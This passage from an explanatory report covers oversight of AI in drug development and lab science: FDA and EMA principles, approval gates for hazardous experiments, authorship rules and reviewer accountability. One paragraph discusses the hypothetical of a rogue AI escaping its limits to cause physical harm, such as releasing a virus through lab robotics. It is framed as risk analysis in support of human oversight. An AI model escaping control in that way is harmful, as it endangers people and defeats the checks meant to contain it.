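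The framework is still a draft, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* listed it as awaiting completion in mid-2026. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules. In July the agency added to its plans for the year a separate guide on checking AI-based software used in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

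The pace of further work is uncertain. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency has lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's AI efforts. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

FDA staff also use AI. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a language model that helps them write and summarise reports, and plans for AI agents to support premarket drug reviews. If a company and its regulator relied on the same model, both could miss the same mistake.

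### The joint US–European principles

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development. The principles, set out in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), cover evidence from laboratory and animal studies through to manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs on sale. In *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* (2026), the lawyer Craig Bleifer notes that the principles aren't formal guidance but may indicate future rules.

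The principles call for "human-centric" design and oversight in proportion to the model's risk, but they don't name any decision that a person must approve. They also recommend that companies involve specialists in both the AI and its field of use, and re-evaluate systems on a schedule.

The eighth principle matters most in practice because it calls for tests of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions". A company would need to measure its model's accuracy as well as how well its staff performed with the model, including how often they accepted a wrong answer.

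### Approvals for hazardous work

Neither Article 14 nor the joint principles requires special approval for experiments that AI chooses. Older rules still apply to those experiments, because they depend on what the work involves and not on who thought of it. The FDA states explicitly that a company using AI in trials must still follow the regulations on informed consent, ethics review and permission to test new drugs in people.

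These are some of the main US approvals. The last column applies the inaction test to them.

| Work | Who reviews it | If the reviewer does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetically modifying a disease-causing bacterium, at an institution with federal funding for such work | The institution's biosafety committee | The work can't start |
| A federally funded study in live vertebrate animals | The institution's animal care and use committee | The work can't start |
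| A trial of a new drug in people: ethics | An institutional review board | The trial can't start |
| The same trial: permission from the regulator | The FDA | The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application |

The ethics board must approve the trial before it starts, while the FDA has a month to block it. The FDA's role corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a limited time to veto. The arrangement still protects volunteers reasonably well, because either body can stop the trial and a month is long enough to read the application.

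Some biological experiments need an extra check. Suppose the chemistry group's AI system suggests giving a dangerous bacterium a gene for resistance to an important antibiotic, to see whether the new compound still works. Under the National Institutes of Health's 2024 guidelines on genetic modification, the group may need approval from the agency's director as well as the local committee if the bacterium doesn't naturally acquire that resistance and the change could make a disease harder to control. By contrast, researchers may start some low-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee.

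Ordinary chemistry has no equivalent committee. US workplace safety rules require a laboratory that uses hazardous chemicals to have a written plan stating which operations need the employer's approval first, so the chemistry group has to choose many of its approval gates itself. A plan written for chemists may assume that a trained person will notice when a routine reaction becomes an unusual one, so the group should revise it before a robot starts choosing reactions.

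Committees can also approve a broader range of work than they have considered. If a biologist proposed 20 changes to a gene, the committee could discuss each one, but an AI system might search through 10,000, and a protocol that permitted "changes to this gene" would cover them all. The committee could instead approve a list of changes, as the Toronto researcher did with wells and injections, and require the system to stop before going beyond it.

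In a clinical trial, an algorithm can choose among doses that the approved protocol allows, but a dose outside that range needs new approval from the ethics board. The board's rules let staff remove an immediate hazard to participants without waiting for approval, for example by stopping a dangerous treatment.

Le Cong thinks the risk that an AI system will escape its limits and cause physical harm is fairly low. He told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice to make and release a virus, and that manufacturing rules and inspections add barriers. This argument is good for a chatbot but weaker for a laboratory where robots already do the physical work, and Cong acknowledges that developers are making progress in connecting AI to such equipment. He suggests having people judge the risk of actions such as editing a human gene.

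### Who answers for a published claim

Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has told journals not to list AI tools as authors, because a tool can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors must disclose their use of AI and answer for whatever it contributed.

To be an author under these recommendations, a person must contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Being accountable includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about the work's accuracy.

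Approving the final paper meets only one of those conditions. A researcher who used HLER to choose a question, examined the analysis and revised the manuscript would have a reasonable claim to authorship, but someone who let the system run and accepted its 7,282-word paper unread would not. If a system did everything by itself, a journal that followed the recommendations would have no one to list as an author.

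Accountability doesn't require an author to check every line personally. Levent Alpöge hadn't mastered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when he released it, but other people could run the proof checker to check whether the steps were valid. Experimental scientists rarely have such a tool, so the A-Lab's researchers had to recheck their software's work by hand.

Cong says it is unclear how researchers should preserve and report AI's part in an experiment when they submit results to regulators. The chemistry group could keep the model version, the instructions, the data and the name of whoever approved each step, because these may be impossible to reconstruct two years later.

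### A reviewer who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The comparison is to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer at an approval gate could easily end up in this position. Suppose the head of the laboratory sends one chemist all 200 of the system's daily results, far too many to check properly, and the chemist approves them all. When a false result reaches a journal, the chemist is on record as having approved it.

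Wilson and colleagues quote a similar worry from Ben Green, who studies government algorithms. He argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Wilson and colleagues also point to two EU measures that gave organisations a reason to include a person in a token, vaguely defined role. A proposed law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a part. Data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision rests solely on automated processing.

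Neither example comes from science, and laboratories differ from government offices because scientists usually want credit for the results. Senior researchers therefore tend to put their names on the paper and take on the duties of authors. But the danger is real for a technician or junior chemist who approves individual steps and has no say over the workload.

The usual reply is that whoever is responsible for a decision should have the authority and resources to make it properly. Drug manufacturing has worked this way for decades. US rules make a factory's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting each drug product, and give it the authority to reject products and access to adequate testing laboratories. In its draft, the FDA cites these rules as still applying when a manufacturer uses AI. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires organisations that use high-risk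 systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Under this principle, the head of the laboratory bears most of the blame for the 200 results, because he or she set the workload and could have hired more reviewers or slowed the system down. The chemist bears some blame too, for signing for checks that never happened. A chemist with four results a day, the right data and the authority to reject results would have no such excuse.

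The principle is harder to apply when different people have the authority and the knowledge. The company that built the model may be the only one able to explain its mistakes, but it doesn't know what the laboratory is using it for. The head of the laboratory controls the budget but may not understand the chemistry. Dividing responsibility among everyone involved can lead each to assume someone else has checked.

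The group could avoid some of this by writing down before a run starts who can reject a result, how long they have to review each one, and who sets the workload. If the chemist then asks for fewer results and the head refuses, the refusal should go in the same record as the approvals.
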